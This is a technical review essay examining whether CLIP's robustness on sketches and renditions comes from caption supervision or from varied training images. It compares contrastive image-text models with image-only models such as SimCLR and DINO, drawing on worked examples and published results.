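Older backbones have the semantic features needed to handle at least some changes of background. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 can learn to recognise the bird and still classify the image by the water behind it. It is harder to judge whether these backbones lack the features needed for renditions. In the cheating test, the features held enough information to classify sketches and paintings, but only after fine-tuning on the other domains. The test also doesn't show whether a backbone has one feature for "cow" in every style or a separate feature for each style. A backbone with separate features would fail on a new style even though its features pass the test.

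Camelyon17 is the best evidence here for missing features, but it gives little support to the idea that the missing features are semantic. The BYOL backbone learned from everyday photographs without labels or captions, and its training included nothing about what a tumour is. A wide range of visual features may have been enough.

These results also complicate comparisons between CLIP and ordinary ImageNet classifiers. CLIP can compute its last layer from the written names of the classes, whereas an ImageNet classifier fits its last layer to labelled photographs, including the shortcuts in them. When CLIP does better on sketches, the reason could be its image features, its last layer or both. Researchers could compare the backbones more fairly by freezing each one and training a new last layer on the same pictures.

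## What semantically rich features are and how image-text pretraining learns them

Advocates of CLIP often attribute its accuracy on new styles to semantically rich features, but the phrase has no settled definition. Mangla, Chandhok and colleagues (2022) write of "semantic understanding" in *INDIGO*, and Niu, Li and colleagues (2022) write of "uniform and robust semantic representations" in *Domain-Unified Prompt Representations for Source-Free Domain Generalization*. These phrases could refer to at least four properties, which researchers can test separately.

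| Property | What it means | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Style invariance | Pictures of one class have similar vectors in every style | Is a drawn cow closer to a photographed cow than to a drawn camel? |
| Linear readability | A linear classifier can recover many concepts, such as species, colour and setting | Train linear probes for many different tasks |
| Caption match | A picture's vector is closer to the vector of its own description than to those of other descriptions | Classify pictures by comparing them with written class names |
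| Human agreement | Pictures that people find similar have similar vectors | Compare the vectors with people's similarity ratings |

A backbone can have one of these properties and lack another. In an invented example, a backbone computes only two features. The first is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the second is 3 for a photograph and −3 for a drawing. A photographed cow is then (1, 3), a drawn cow (1, −3) and a photographed camel (−1, 3). Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The photographed cow has a similarity of 0.8 to the photographed camel and −0.8 to the drawn cow, so this backbone is far from style-invariant. Yet a linear classifier that uses only the first feature classifies every animal correctly, and one that uses only the second classifies every style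 correctly. If the text vectors are (1, 0) for "cow" and (−1, 0) for "camel", every picture is also closer to the correct word than to the wrong one, with similarities of 0.32 and −0.32.

Removing the second feature would make the backbone perfectly style-invariant, but then no classifier using its features could distinguish a drawing from a photograph. Increasing style invariance can therefore reduce linear readability.

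### How CLIP trains

CLIP learned from 400 million pictures collected from the internet with their accompanying text. It was trained to pick out which of 32,768 randomly sampled texts came with a given picture, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's early 2021 announcement of the model.

The model has two encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, which a linear layer then maps to a size shared by both encoders. The resulting vectors are scaled to length 1. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $z_i$ be the vector of picture $i$ and $t_j$ the vector of caption $j$. Their dot product $s_{ij} = z_i \cdot t_j$ is their cosine similarity, and these products form an $N \times N$ matrix. The diagonal entries are the similarities of the $N$ true pairs, and the other entries are those of mismatched pairs.

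The loss, which Mangla and colleagues write out in full, has one part for choosing captions and one for choosing pictures:

$$L_I = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}, \qquad L_T = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}, \qquad L = \frac{L_I + L_T}{2}$$

The fraction in $L_I$ is the probability the model gives to the right caption for picture $i$, and the fraction in $L_T$ is the probability it gives to the right picture for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights. A smaller $\tau$ makes the same difference in similarity produce a larger ratio between probabilities. The loss is called contrastive because it compares each true pair with mismatched ones, and symmetric because it does this both from picture to caption and from caption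 to picture.

Here is an invented batch of three pairs.

| Similarity | "a cow on a beach" | "a drawing of a cow" | "a camel on sand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cow on a beach | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drawing of a cow | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Photograph of a camel on sand | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the right caption for the first picture gets a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^2) \approx 0.58$. The right captions in the other two rows get 0.71 and 0.26, so $L_I$ is 0.75. In the columns, the right pictures get probabilities of 0.42, 0.71 and 0.47, so $L_T$ is 0.66. The total loss is 0.70, compared with $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for random guessing.

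The model's worst mistake is matching the camel picture to the cow caption, apparently because of the sand. The loss is most sensitive to two entries of the matrix, the camel picture's similarity to its own caption and to the cow caption. If training raises the first to 0.4 and lowers the second to 0.1, the total loss falls to 0.31. Because both photographs show sand, the image encoder has to pick up something about the animal to produce these changes.

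This objective does not require style invariance. The batch contains only one drawing, so the model could match it to its caption without detecting the cow. In a batch with hundreds of drawings, the model would need to detect the cow too, but recognising that the picture is a drawing would still help. The loss also treats "a drawing of a cow" as a wrong caption for the photo of a cow, so it pushes that photo and caption apart.

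### Classifying pictures without labelled examples

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes each class name into a template (the prompt), such as "a photo of a cow", and passes it through the text encoder. The model then picks the class $k$ whose text vector is most similar to the picture's:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; z \cdot t_k$$

This method, called zero-shot classification, needs no labelled pictures for the task, and adding a class takes only a new line of text. Addepalli, Asokan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification* that the text vectors serve as the weights of an ordinary last layer. The wording of the prompts can matter a good deal, and OpenAI admits that finding a good one sometimes takes trial and error. Niu and colleagues wrote prompts for many styles, such as watercolour, and combined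 the resulting vectors into one per class.

Addepalli and colleagues also measured how much CLIP's image vectors depend on style. They classified images from one domain at a time, changing only the vectors representing each class. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the test domains.

| What stands for each class | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text vector of "A photo of a {class}" | 96.1 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
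| Average image vector, from the other domains | 79.0 | 48.2 | 71.4 |
| Average image vector, from the test domain itself | 93.1 | 69.3 | 78.2 |
| Average of the ten most similar pictures of the class, from the other domains | 92.2 | 76.4 | 76.4 |

On PACS, replacing the text vectors with average pictures from the other three domains lowered the score by 17 points, and taking the averages from the test domain instead recovered most of that loss. So CLIP's vectors for a class change with style. On VLCS, even averages from the test domain did much worse than the text vectors, which suggests that an average picture represents a class only crudely, whatever the style. The last row is more favourable to CLIP and suggests that pictures of a class in different styles share something, though they don't form one tight group.

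Addepalli and colleagues attribute the richness of these features to the captions. Training on labels pulls the representations of all cat pictures together, whereas a caption such as "A brown cat sitting on a sofa" encourages the encoder to record colour, pose and furniture as well.

### What a caption adds to a label

A label chosen from ImageNet's 1,000 classes carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of information. Picking one text out of 32,768 provides up to 15 bits, though less in practice because web captions are noisy, so the difference is modest.

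The larger difference is in which features each kind of training rewards. Training on class labels rewards only features that help separate the classes, as Zhang and Bottou argued. In image-text pretraining, the model has to match each image to its own caption among thousands. If the caption describes a brown cow on a beach, some of the others may also mention cows, beaches or brown animals. Features for species, colour, place and style can all help, and the next batch will need a different combination. OpenAI offers a similar intuition for why the task should teach a wide variety of visual concepts.

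This is a good reason to expect that a linear classifier can read the features, and the early evidence supported it. OpenAI trained linear probes on 26 datasets, and the best CLIP model beat the best publicly available ImageNet model on 20 of them.

But captions don't teach everything. OpenAI found that zero-shot CLIP was only slightly better than guessing at counting objects and at estimating the distance to the nearest car in a photo. It read 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people.

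### CLIP's first robustness results

CLIP became famous in this field after its developers compared their best zero-shot model, a large Vision Transformer, with an ordinary ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet in 2021. Both models classified 76.2% of ImageNet's own test images correctly, but CLIP was far more accurate on the shifted test sets.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
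|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, the last column roughly measures CLIP's effective robustness. The ImageNet-A figure deserves the least weight because of how its pictures were chosen. The results on sketches, renditions and household objects are better evidence, and CLIP's leads of 35 to 51 points there are far larger than any gain from earlier robustness techniques. OpenAI reports that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted pictures.

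OpenAI suggested that models trained on ImageNet exploit patterns specific to that dataset, which zero-shot CLIP cannot do because it was not trained on ImageNet. To test this, the developers froze CLIP's backbone and trained a new last layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs. This removed most of CLIP's effective robustness. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

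This is also a fairer comparison of the two backbones, but the result depends on whether we measure accuracy on the shifted images alone or relative to ImageNet accuracy. CLIP still classified about 84% of the renditions in ImageNet-R correctly, more than twice the ResNet-101's score, so its features must contain a lot of information that never reached the ResNet-101's last layer. But CLIP was now also much more accurate on ImageNet, and relative to that accuracy it was about as robust as the best earlier ImageNet models.

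A second experiment compared zero-shot CLIP, whose classifier is made from text, with a last layer trained on the same image features using 16 labelled pictures per class. The trained layer matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate on the shifted sets. Since the features were identical, part of CLIP's original advantage must come from the text-based classifier rather than the backbone.

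CLIP's developers acknowledged that these results don't isolate language as the cause. Besides being trained with captions, CLIP differed from the ResNet-101 in architecture, size, and the number and variety of its training images.

### Neurons that respond to a concept

Other evidence comes from individual neurons, each of which is a single feature in one of the network's layers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) searched for the pictures that most strongly activate each neuron in a CLIP model. The best-known neuron they found, the "Spider-Man" neuron, responds to photographs of spiders and of the comic-book character in costume, to drawings of the character, and to a picture of the written word "spider".

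Neuroscientists had earlier found cells in the human brain that behave similarly, such as one that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. For contrast, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a neuron from Inception v1 (also known as GoogLeNet) that responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn ones. The comparison suggests that older networks lacked neurons that respond across styles, but a single face detector doesn't prove it.

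*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites a 2022 study in which CLIP features responded to themes such as death or music in pictures that did not look alike. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports neurons that respond to both a colour and the word for it.

OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, also describes neurons that respond to art styles. So CLIP keeps information about both style and content, much like the two-feature backbone above. The researchers could not find a neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP can often recognise photographs taken there, so a list of single neurons leaves out some of what the features contain.

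Because the model responds to written words, text in an image can make it misclassify the image. One neuron fires for both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and adding such text to a picture of a dog made the model classify the picture as a piggy bank. People would hardly call that picture similar to a piggy bank, so the model departs from human judgements of similarity here, even though it matches images to ordinary captions well.

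There is less evidence about agreement with humans in general. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) compared networks with brain scans and reached the conclusion in its title. The hippocampus is in the part of the brain where the Halle Berry cells were found. Resembling activity there is related to matching human judgements of similarity, but not the same as it.

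### The argument for pretraining

Researchers in domain generalisation built on these results quickly. Their case for CLIP-type backbones, which they rarely set out in full, has four premises:

1. The features of older backbones are tied to style and texture.
2. Image-text pretraining produces features that follow meaning.
3. These features carry over to domains that the model has not seen.
4. They survive adaptation to a particular task.

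Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Vision and Language Integration for Domain Generalization* that colours and textures learned from photographs may be useless for sketches, which consist of simple outlines. They propose using language to connect images in different styles, but acknowledge that words can be ambiguous. When they asked GPT-3.5 to describe a husky and a grey wolf, it gave nearly the same description for both.

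For the second premise, Mangla and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss teaches a model to focus on cues that define a class, such as a giraffe's long neck, rather than texture. They found that a ResNet-50 trained by CLIP did better across the domains of Office-Home than networks trained on ImageNet or on its repainted version, Stylized-ImageNet. This comparison is better than the one with ResNet-101 because CLIP shares an architecture with one of the other networks, but CLIP still trained on far more pictures, and more varied ones. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the data requires comparisons with DINO, a family of models trained without captions.

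Niu and colleagues relied most heavily on the third premise. They used only prompts, with no pictures from the training domains, and on most of the standard benchmarks they matched or came close to methods that did train on those pictures. The exception was the camera-trap dataset Terra Incognita, where they suspect the difficulty was rare animals such as bobcats, which look much like cats. The domains in the other benchmarks were probably not "unseen", because CLIP's web data contains plenty of drawings and paintings. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) still use the premise in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, writing that features learned from images and text are less tied to the look of a particular domain and so improve robustness. They add that these features may suit thermal images poorly, since the models learned mainly from ordinary colour pictures.

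The fourth premise, that a method should preserve CLIP's visual features, is usually implicit in the method's design. Mangla and colleagues kept CLIP's image vector and combined it with the features of a second network trained on the task. Others freeze the text encoder and adjust the image encoder while trying to keep it close to its pretrained state. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify this premise as the common assumption of recent work and reject it.

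### Disagreement over the second premise

Lyou and colleagues used PACS to measure how much information image and text vectors carry about a picture's class and domain. The image vectors of CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary ViT all carried substantial information about the domain. Text vectors carried almost none, even though the captions described style. The researchers therefore did not use CLIP's image vectors to guide training. Instead, they trained an image encoder to place each picture near the fixed text vector of its class, and penalised spread within each class. They reported better results than earlier methods on the standard benchmarks.

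Text vectors may still carry some style information. Niu and colleagues found that prompts naming the same class in different styles produced fairly scattered vectors. They then trained a small network that brought these vectors closer together. *SHED* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between images, which carry both class and style information, and prompts, which carry only basic cues to the class. It removes the style information from both before comparing them.

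The theoretical argument against keeping style is that a network has limited capacity, so any capacity used for style is unavailable for content. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues instead that forcing a whole model to ignore the domain can erase fine-grained features learned in pretraining. Its method gives the image encoder a second output for the domain and trains the class output to be uncorrelated with it.

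If the last layer of the two-feature backbone is trained on photographs of both animals, style is the same in every training picture, so the layer can ignore it and will work on drawings. If the layer is instead trained on photographs of cows and drawings of camels, style predicts the animal perfectly, and the style feature has three times the range of the animal feature, so the layer can use style as a shortcut. A rich set of features includes some that can become new shortcuts, and how much harm they do depends on the data used to train the last layer.

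## Whether language or varied images make the features robust

CLIP far outperforms ImageNet classifiers on shifted pictures, and people often attribute this to its training on captions. But CLIP also trained on far more varied pictures, and training on such pictures without any text might make a network just as robust. Researchers have tested this by training networks on the same pictures with and without captions.

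### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues listed five possible causes of the robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out the number of images by citing an earlier finding that training on less of the same data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both a caption and a label. Much of ImageNet comes from Flickr, where people posted photographs with titles, descriptions and tags, but the standard release contains only the labels. Using the web addresses listed in an older release, they recovered the original text for 463,622 training pictures and called the result ImageNet-Captions. One photograph of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The text includes the class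 name for 94% of the pictures.

For a given ImageNet accuracy, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, trained on the pictures and their text, was about as accurate on most of the shifted test sets as the same encoder trained on the pictures and their labels. Both were well below OpenAI's CLIP by this measure. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

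The captions also made the models much less accurate. With titles, descriptions and tags as captions, CLIP training reached 31.5% on ImageNet, while label training reached 48.7%. Replacing the captions with a template that contained only the class name raised CLIP training to 50.5%.

This low accuracy weakens the test. The best model trained on real captions correctly classified 10.9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R and 2.7% of the sketches, so any benefit from language would have been hard to detect. The training pictures were also nearly all photographs. Captions may help a network connect drawings with photographs, but only if the training set contains drawings.

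A second experiment partly avoids both problems. YFCC-15M is a set of about 15 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions, and CLIP models trained on it show effective robustness. Fang and colleagues started with a Vision Transformer trained on these pictures without their text. Its training used SimCLR, which distorts each picture in two random ways and trains the network to match the two versions with each other rather than with other pictures. To give the network a classifier, they searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the 1.7 million pictures whose text named exactly one. They then fine-tuned the network on those pictures, using the class name as an ordinary label.

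| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average over shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels found by text search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. The second model's training did use some language, because its labels came from captions. But a simple text search produced those labels, without a text encoder, and only 11% of the pictures received one. A network therefore does not need to learn from full captions to become about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same pictures.

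The two remaining candidates, training by comparison and the wording of CLIP's prompts, made little difference. Networks trained on ImageNet with SimCLR's successor and two other methods that compare pictures with each other had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred variations of the prompts, including random words around the class name. Some variations seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing its answers with random guesses had the same effect. These results rule out the wording of the prompts as the cause, but building the classifier out of text may still give an advantage, as OpenAI's experiments had suggested.

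Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. On this account, language helps indirectly, by making a varied training set easier to collect, because web images that already come with text don't need to be labelled.

"Almost entirely" may be too strong, because the choice of network may also matter. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) trained several CLIP-type models with different networks on the same 12 million captioned pictures. Average accuracy on five ImageNet variants was 27.2% with a standard Vision Transformer and 35.2% with Mamba networks, which process their input step by step rather than comparing every part with every other. But these are raw accuracies, not effective robustness, and all the image encoders had been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the difference may reflect a generally better network.

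### A theoretical case for captions

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, replied that varied images cannot fully explain the robustness. They proved that models trained contrastively on captions can rely less on shortcuts than models trained on labels, even when the images are the same, and described two ways this happens.

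One mechanism is intra-class contrasting. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network trained on labels can rely on the grass, which varies less from picture to picture than the cows do. CLIP, by contrast, has to match a picture of a brown cow to "a brown cow on grass" and not to "a white cow on grass". Both captions mention grass, so the image encoder has to represent the cow to tell them apart.

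To make this precise, Xue and colleagues use linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss. After training, the similarity between a picture with features $u$ and a text with features $v$ is then approximately

$$u^\top C\, v, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\left[u\,v^\top\right]$$

where the average runs over the training pairs. A feature that varies a lot, and whose variation the captions describe, has a large entry on the diagonal of $C$ and so counts for more.

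The formula can be applied to the earlier two-feature model, in which shape $x$ is a noisy guide to the animal and ground colour $s$ matches it in 95% of training cases. If the captions record both features exactly, the average of $x^2$ is 2, that of $s^2$ is 1 and that of $xs$ is 0.9. The prompt "a photo of a cow" mentions no ground, so its features are $(1, 0)$, and a picture's similarity to it is

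$$\begin{pmatrix} x & s \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = 2x + 0.9\,s$$

The weight of ground colour relative to shape is now 0.45, compared with 1.47 in the best classifier for the training labels. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

| Classifier | Weight on ground relative to shape | Training data | Ground unrelated to animal | Animals on the unusual ground |
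|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the training labels | 1.47 | 96% | 66% | 32% |
| Contrastive, captions name only the animal and the ground | 0.90 | 95% | 76% | 54% |
| Contrastive, captions also describe the animal's appearance | 0.45 | 92% | 82% | 71% |
| Shape only | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Contrastive training with descriptive captions lowers accuracy by 4 points on the training distribution but raises it by 16 points after the shift. If the captions leave out the animal's appearance, much of that gain disappears, and accuracy on cows standing on sand is barely better than guessing.

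The theorems for this case make stronger assumptions. The shortcut must agree with the label in nearly every training example and hardly vary otherwise, the core feature must vary a lot, and the pictures must have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. Label training then gets at most two-thirds of the shifted test pictures right, and at most a third of those where the shortcut is misleading. With the same noise in the core feature as in the table, contrastive training gets at least 81% of the pictures right overall and 69% of the misleading ones. No classifier could exceed 85% overall.

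Xue and colleagues represent each prompt by the average features of its class in the test distribution, which in effect builds in the fact that cows and grass are unrelated there. This seemingly generous assumption matters little in the two-feature model. With the training average instead, the prompt for "cow" becomes $(1, 0.9)$ and accuracy after the shift falls only from 82% to about 80%.

The other mechanism is inter-class feature sharing, in which captions for one class provide information about another. Most photographs labelled "tree" show green leaves, so a model trained on labels can treat greenness as part of being a tree. A photograph of a wolf may have a bare tree in the background. The label "wolf" leaves out the tree, but a caption might mention it, and CLIP can then learn that trees are not always green.

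In the theoretical model for this case, every class has a core feature and a stronger shortcut that always agree in training. Both also occur in pictures of other classes, where they are weaker and unrelated to each other. Suppose the shortcut is ten times as strong as the core feature, and both are a third of their usual strength in other classes. Xue and colleagues prove that a model trained on labels then classifies at most 60% of images correctly after the shift, while a contrastively trained model classifies all of them correctly if there are enough classes. By their formula, it needs about 3,600 classes here, and with fewer it classifies at most 50% correctly. If captions mention the features that appear from other classes only half the time, it needs about twice as many classes. If captions contain only the label, no number of classes is enough, and captions don't improve robustness.

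This last result fits Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP training on template captions behaves like ordinary classification. The need for thousands of classes may also explain why a benefit from language would be hard to see on ImageNet, which has 1,000. However, the exact threshold comes from a very simplified model.

### How well the experiments support the theory

Xue and colleagues first tested the theory on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In training, 99.5% of the digits 0–4 were on shades of blue and 99.5% of the digits 5–9 on shades of red, while the test backgrounds were random. The "captions" were short vectors that described the digit and the colour in varying detail. On the shifted test set, contrastive training was more accurate than label training when the captions were specific about the digit, but it lost much of its accuracy when they were vague about it.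 How specifically the captions described the background's shade made almost no difference, as the theory predicts.

They then trained on real captioned pictures from MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Among models with the same accuracy on unshifted images, those trained contrastively were more accurate on the shifted sets than those trained on labels. This advantage shrank when they replaced the captions with labels, and also when they changed the loss to stop contrasting pictures with the captions of other pictures in the same class.

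These experiments are limited. The comparison with label training used a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders to save computing time, so it gives little evidence of how captions shape a backbone. The contrastive models were also less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the two methods had similar raw accuracy on shifted ones. Xue and colleagues found the effect of intra-class contrasting only when they trained encoders from scratch, not in the small networks.

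The theory also concerns CLIP's zero-shot classifier, not its image features alone, so using linear probes to compare backbones cannot refute it. Xue and colleagues stress that training a new linear classifier on the features brings back the weakness of training on labels, because that classifier can use the shortcut again. OpenAI likewise found that training a last layer on ImageNet removed most of CLIP's effective robustness.

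### When captions help

Caption quality also matters in practice. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, its closest counterpart without text, in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* They used the same images, ResNet-50 and random distortions for both, then trained linear probes on 12 other classification tasks. Matching the distortions mattered because CLIP's average accuracy on those tasks was about 10% lower with only its usual resizing and cropping.

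Pretrained on the roughly 120,000 pictures in MSCOCO, each with five captions by paid annotators, SimCLR averaged 56.0% accuracy on the other tasks. CLIP averaged 57.5% with one caption per picture and 61.3% with one of the five chosen at random each time. Flickr text gave a very different result. The table shows average accuracy after pretraining on 100,000 pictures from YFCC, where some of the captions came from BLIP, an image-captioning model.

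| Text used in pretraining | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|
| None (SimCLR) | 55.5% |
| Original Flickr text | 34.7% |
| One BLIP caption per picture | 54.8% |
| Five BLIP captions per picture | 58.8% |

People on Flickr rarely describe what is visible in their photographs. Replacing their text with plain descriptions, while keeping the same pictures, raised accuracy by 20 points. Inconsistent wording also reduces accuracy. When Santurkar and colleagues built artificial captions from MSCOCO's object labels, CLIP averaged 59.2% with captions that listed every object and always used the same word for each, and 56.6% with captions that used random synonyms and left some objects out.

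More data partly makes up for poor text. Captions reduced accuracy when the training set had fewer than about 50,000 images from MSCOCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions or 500,000 from YFCC, and increased it when the set was larger. Giving SimCLR more images did not close the gap. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that a caption can be worth more than any number of additional images, at least for a method like SimCLR.

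ImageNet-Captions has 463,622 pictures with Flickr text, just below the size at which such text began to help in Santurkar and colleagues' experiments. Fang and colleagues may therefore have tested captions on too few pictures for them to help. This objection applies less to their YFCC-15M experiment, which used about 30 times as many pictures. The two studies are also only loosely comparable, because Santurkar and colleagues measured how well features transfer to new tasks, with labelled examples for each task, rather than how well a classifier copes with a distribution shift.

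### The same ten million pictures

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer methods and more pictures. They trained a CLIP model and a DINO model on the same 10 million web pictures, with the same Vision Transformer and number of passes through the data. DINO uses no text. It trains a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher network when the two are given different crops of the same picture. The teacher is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the student. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes on the trained backbones.

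| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (a replication of CIFAR-10) | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |

The captions made a large difference for cars and birds, where classes look alike and web text often gives the exact name. They did not help with flowers, so captions do not always improve fine distinctions. CLIP was no more robust than DINO on the replicated test sets. Both models lost about 13 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and CLIP lost slightly more on CIFAR-10.1.

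Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of pictures that one model treats as very similar but the other does not. CLIP tended to group pictures that show the same kind of object or contain the same written text, even in different styles. DINO tended to group pictures with similar colours and styles. By this measure, captions produced features that follow meaning more closely, which is the second premise in the argument for pretraining. However, Liu and colleagues did not find that such features make a classifier more robust.

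That negative result covers only mild shifts. ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 keep the style of the original pictures, so a network that groups pictures by style is at no disadvantage. If CLIP's grouping by object helps, it should do so on sketches and renditions, which Liu and colleagues did not test. They also used linear probes, which remove any advantage of a text-based classifier. Their results agree with those of Fang and colleagues but do not cover the shifts on which CLIP's original lead was largest.

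### Training on billions of pictures without captions

Image-only models used to be trained on much smaller datasets than CLIP was. *DINOv2* (2023) presented the first image-only features that came close to caption-trained ones on a wide range of tests without fine-tuning, but its training images came from a different source than CLIP's.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, removed that difference. They trained DINOv2-style models, called Web-DINO, on 2 billion captioned web images without the captions, and CLIP models on the same images with the captions. They then attached each frozen backbone to a language model and asked it questions about images from 16 benchmarks, including questions on general knowledge, spatial relations, charts and written text. The table shows average scores for models of increasing size.

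| Backbone parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion | 5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, web pictures with captions | 52.3 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| Web-DINO, same pictures without captions | 49.0 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Web-DINO, ImageNet pictures only | 46.4 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 46.3 | (not trained) |

Captions gave the smaller models an advantage that disappeared as the models grew. The bottom row is at least as relevant to the question of variety, because a larger network brought no improvement on ImageNet's pictures, while every increase in size helped on web pictures.

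The choice of web images also matters. Web-DINO was initially poor at reading charts and documents, a skill that many researchers had attributed to captions. Fan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on only the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents. Its score on questions about such images rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 of a CLIP model trained on the full set with captions.

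None of this directly measures robustness. Answering varied questions about web pictures requires broad features, but the language model had millions of examples from which to learn how to use those features. Linear probes on the best Web-DINO model and on a large public CLIP-type model were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, at 86.5% and 86.4%, but these scores don't measure how well either probe would do on sketches.

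DINOv3, the largest model in the DINO series, was trained on 1.689 billion pictures selected from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its frozen features are much better than those of caption-trained models at locating things within a picture. In one test, models had to match corresponding points on two objects of the same class, such as the left ears of two cats. DINOv3 matched 58.7% of the points correctly, compared with 42.6% for SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP. So training on images alone can produce features that connect the same part across different individuals, which is one reasonable meaning of "semantic".

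*DINOv3* includes a distribution-shift test in which a linear classifier trained on ImageNet has to recognise the household objects of ObjectNet. A short extra phase of training on larger images improved accuracy at high resolution and slightly reduced it at low resolution. This effect is unrelated to captions or image variety, so any comparison between CLIP and DINO models on ObjectNet has to control for it.

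### Word meaning without captions

Image models trained without captions are still exposed to language, because many pictures contain writing. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether image-only models learn anything about what written words mean. They printed 1,481 words on 96 background photographs and ran the pictures through each model. From each resulting vector, they subtracted the vector for the same background with the lettering scrambled into a meaningless texture. They then averaged the differences over the backgrounds to get one vector per word, which makes it possible to test whether words with related meanings have similar vectors.

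In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of printed country names had their capital among the ten nearest of 1,560 other words. The figure was 55% for CLIP and almost zero for DINOv2, compared with 0.6% by chance. Spelling cannot explain why a pair like "germany" and "berlin" would be close. Synonyms were matched much less often, at most 10% of the time by a DINOv3 model and 20% by CLIP. In the second-largest DINOv3 model, printed object names were also close to photographs of those objects. For more than half of 200 names, the named class ranked first among 1,000.

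Smaller DINOv3 models showed this weakly or not at all. The 1-billion-parameter Web-DINO did not show it either, although it is larger than one of the two successful models, so size alone does not explain the result. Gjølbye and colleagues could not establish where the knowledge came from. DINOv3 may have picked up associations between words that appear together in Instagram pictures, which often have text added to them. In that case, the model would have learned from language through the text in its training images.

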